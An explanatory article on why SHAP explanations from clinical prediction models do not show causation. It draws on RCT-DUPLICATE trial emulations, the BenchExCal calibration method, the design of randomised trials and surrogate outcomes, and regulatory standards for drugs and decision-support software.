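In unadjusted claims data, patients taking the diabetes drug tested in the LEADER trial had 43% fewer cardiovascular events than the comparison group. Most of that difference was not caused by the drug. A predictive model trained on such data would have learned this kind of association, and SHAP values would have correctly reflected it.

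Some of the mismatches arose because the trial and the emulation made different comparisons. Claims contain no patients on placebo, so the team compared the new drug tested in SAVOR-TIMI with an older, much cheaper one. People who get expensive new drugs tend to be better off, and claims record this poorly. In IMPACT, 38% of participants were already taking the full three-drug treatment, and the trial withdrew part of it from some of them at random. A comparison of people who start treatment in ordinary practice does not reproduce this withdrawal.

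Wang and Schneeweiss therefore divided the trials by how closely the claims data could reproduce their design. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 closest emulations and 0.53 for the other 16. This is encouraging, but they devised the division after running into the difficulties, and ONTARGET counts as a close emulation despite its poor match. The correlations are also somewhat fragile, since removing one or two unusual trials from the full set moved its correlation to anywhere between 0.44 and 0.86.

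A prediction made before the trial reports is a fairer test, because nobody can adjust the method to match the result. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *U.S. Food and Drug Administration Webinar on the RCT-DUPLICATE Initiative* (2026) lists seven such predictions, six of which can now be compared with a trial result.

| Trial | Emulation, before the trial result | Trial result (95% confidence interval) | Emulation inside the interval? |
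|---|---|---|---|
| CAROLINA | 0.91 | 0.98 (0.84 to 1.14) | Yes |
| GRADE | 1.01 | 0.79 (0.72 to 0.88) | No |
| SEPRA | 1.30 | 1.16 (0.89 to 1.51) | Yes |
| SOUL | 0.85 | 0.86 (0.77 to 0.96) | Yes |
| PRONOUNCE | 1.35 | 1.28 (0.59 to 2.79) | Yes |
| COBRRA-VTE | 0.67 | 0.44 (0.31 to 0.63) | No |

The most impressive result is for SOUL, a trial of a tablet form of the diabetes drug semaglutide. The emulation's unadjusted estimate was 0.54, but its final estimate was within 0.01 of the trial's. PRONOUNCE provides little evidence because it stopped early and its interval is so wide that almost any prediction would have fallen inside it. The emulation of GRADE clearly missed the trial's result, which the presentation attributes to differences in doses, measurement and clinical practice. The emulation of COBRRA-VTE got the direction right but understated the difference between the drugs, even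 though the team had classed it as a close emulation.

These conditions are close to the best such studies can have. The team chose trials whose treatments, outcomes and main confounders it could find in claims data, and most comparisons were between people who had each just started a drug for the same condition. The myeloma emulations of the revised Trial Pathfinder method had less complete records and did much worse. A hypothesis drawn from a SHAP ranking may concern a laboratory value or blood pressure, which has no prescription to mark time zero and no obvious alternative treatment for comparison.

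A slide deck from Duke University (2022) adds that copying an existing trial is fundamentally different from emulating a hypothetical one. An existing trial gives researchers a sensible, ready-made comparison and a result to check theirs against, neither of which they have for a new hypothesis.

The 2026 presentation proposes a procedure called BenchExCal, for "benchmark, expand, calibrate". The team first emulates a completed trial of the same drug in the same data. If the emulation's result is far from the trial's, the team stops and looks for the reason. If the two are close, it uses the same design for the new question and corrects for the gap it found. Suppose the trial's hazard ratio was 0.80 and the emulation's was 0.72, which is 0.9 times as large. If the new emulation gives 0.81, the corrected estimate is 0.81/0.9 = 0.90. The full method also allows for uncertainty in the gap. The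 correction assumes that the gap is similar for both questions. This is believable in one of the test cases, which goes from preventing blood clots after hip replacement to preventing them after knee replacement. But the presentation calls the assumption untestable, and it becomes harder to accept as the new question differs more from the old one.

Researchers can also check an emulation against control outcomes, where they already know what effect to expect, such as pneumonia for a drug that should not affect it. In RCT-DUPLICATE, 83% of 35 control outcomes were as expected. But five of the six emulations that failed this check still agreed well with their trials, so a failed control is a reason to investigate and not proof that the main result is wrong.

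### What randomisation removes, and what remains

If a trial had assigned doses by coin toss in the earlier example, dose would not have depended on severity, and the plain association between dose and symptoms would have been the causal effect. Randomisation removes this confounding even if the researchers have not measured severity or thought of it, which no emulation or causal discovery algorithm can do. Chance differences between the groups remain, but they shrink as the trial grows, and the confidence interval allows for them. Randomisation protects only the comparison between the groups as originally assigned, so confounding can return if more of the sickest patients drop out of one group than the other.

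A trial also tests a treatment only in the people who take part. The pelacarsen trial enrolled patients with established cardiovascular disease and high Lp(a), so it provides little evidence about healthy 40-year-olds.

A trial's outcome may be a surrogate, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about. A drug can improve the surrogate without helping patients, as the HDL drugs and pelacarsen did. LDL has a much better record as a surrogate. Ray counts five ways of lowering it that have reduced cardiovascular events, but that evidence applies only to LDL and to those five ways of lowering it. A new blood marker highlighted by a team's model has no such record, so a trial showing that a drug lowers the marker would not show that the drug helps patients.

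A trial also does not have to explain why a treatment works. Boge and Mosig describe how James Lind showed in the 18th century that lemons cure scurvy. Doctors went on arguing about the cure for more than a century, because the juice stopped working after it was boiled or touched copper, and limes worked less well than lemons. The discovery of vitamin C accounted for these results. Lithium still has no agreed mechanism, but doctors use it for bipolar disorder because randomised trials support it. An explanation of the biology is valuable, but doctors can act without one as long as they have evidence that the treatment works.

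### Flagging patients and changing a factor

The same model can lead to two different clinical actions, and each requires its own trial. A hospital can use the model to flag high-risk patients, or doctors can try to change a factor that the model's explanation highlighted.

| Highlighted feature | Can it help to flag patients? | What would changing it achieve? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes | Nobody can change it |
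| Blood marker that the disease raises | Yes | Probably nothing for the patient |
| Drug that doctors give to the sickest patients | Yes, while prescribing habits stay the same | Possibly harm, if the drug works |
| Smoking | Yes | A real benefit |

To flag patients, the features need not be causes. The model has to predict well in the hospital that will use it, and somebody has to be able to do something useful for the flagged patients. That second condition is a causal claim too, but it is about the response to the flag. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without extra care. If doctors act on half of the flags and their action prevents a fifth of the deteriorations, the system prevents

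30 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 3

A more accurate model would not help much here, because the limits are how often doctors respond and how well the treatment works. Only a trial that gives some wards the flags and others usual care can measure the whole chain from flag to patient outcome. Randomising wards is better than randomising patients, because a doctor who learns from the flags will also treat the usual-care patients differently.

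A flag that works can also recreate the problem with the asthma rule. If doctors rescue the flagged patients, later data will show such patients doing well, and a model retrained on that data may stop flagging them.

Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, recommend comparing people's decisions with and without explanations while keeping the model's predictions the same. A trial with three groups (usual care, flags, and flags with SHAP values) would show whether the explanations add anything to the flags, but not whether the highlighted features cause the disease. Stan and colleagues make the same distinction about one of the studies they introduce, which relates the services patients receive in hospital to how long they stay. The associations may help a hospital look for bottlenecks, but they do not establish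 that changing a service would shorten anyone's stay.

To test a highlighted factor, a trial has to randomise some way of changing it. The model then has no further role, except perhaps to help choose whom to enrol. The evidence should come in an order that exposes as few patients as possible to a bad idea:

1. Work out what action would change the factor, and whether the factor comes before the outcome at all.
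2. Look for existing trials, which had already tested higher targets in the case of blood pressure after a cardiac arrest.
3. Test the claim with evidence that has different weaknesses from the original data, such as genetics for a lifelong trait or an emulation with better records for a treatment.
4. Run a randomised trial with an outcome that matters to patients.

The third step mainly reduces the number of trials needed, as the earlier probability calculation showed. A team can combine the two questions by using the model to select high-risk patients and then randomising the treatment among them. If the treatment works, the trial supports giving it to patients the model flags, but it does not show whether unflagged patients would have benefited just as much.

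### When a trial is impossible or unnecessary

Researchers cannot ethically assign people to smoke, and the statistician Ronald Fisher used the lack of such trials to insist that the link with lung cancer might not be causal. Boge and Mosig describe how a causal graph can help. If smoking causes cancer by leaving tar in the lungs, researchers can estimate the effect of smoking on tar and the effect of tar on cancer, then combine them. This works even if something unmeasured affects both smoking and cancer, but it requires that tar carries the whole effect and that the unmeasured factor does not affect tar directly. In practice, researchers relied on many kinds of evidence with different weaknesses. They can also run randomised trials of ways to reduce smoking, such as help with quitting.

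Other trials would take too long, or would need more patients than there are with a rare disease. An emulation may then be the best evidence available, and doctors sometimes have to act on it. Whether they do should depend on what happens if the evidence is wrong. Recommending a cheap and harmless change on the basis of a good emulation is defensible, but withdrawing insulin from people with diabetes would need much more evidence.

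Some uses need no trial of the highlighted factor. A hospital that uses a model to plan its beds changes nobody's treatment, and one that deletes an X-ray marker from the images is correcting the model. The RCT-DUPLICATE team asks whether regulators need a new trial for every small extension of a drug's use, such as from one group of patients to a very similar one. In such cases, a completed trial already shows that the drug works in some patients, and the emulation only has to test whether the effect extends to the new use. A possible cause picked from a SHAP ranking has no completed trial behind it. Becaris Publishing's *Can real-world evidence studies replicate the results of randomized clinical trials?* quotes the RCT-DUPLICATE researchers as saying that database studies "are not a substitute for RCTs."

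### What regulators ask for

Regulators apply the same standard to a treatment whether or not a model suggested it. American law requires substantial evidence of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations before a company can sell a new drug. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on artificial intelligence in drug applications asks companies to define the question a model is meant to answer, assess what would happen if the model were wrong, and supply evidence in proportion to that risk. The guidance does not cover the use of AI in drug discovery. A company may therefore use SHAP to find a drug target, but the SHAP explanation will not count as evidence that the drug works.

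Software that flags patients comes under different rules. American law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This gives developers a reason to provide explanations, but meeting the condition doesn't show that the features highlighted in an explanation are causes.

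Regulators accept a surrogate when its record is good enough. The FDA approved enlicitide, a tablet that lowers LDL by more than half, in July 2026, before anyone knew its effect on heart attacks. The European Commission approved obicetrapib in September. secwatch.observer's *European Commission approves obicetrapib (Ubeslo/Evlarco) for hypercholesterolaemia; first approval worldwide* (2026), an automated summary of a company filing, says the approval requires the company to supply the final PREVAIL results. Both decisions rest on decades of trials in which lowering LDL reduced heart attacks and strokes.
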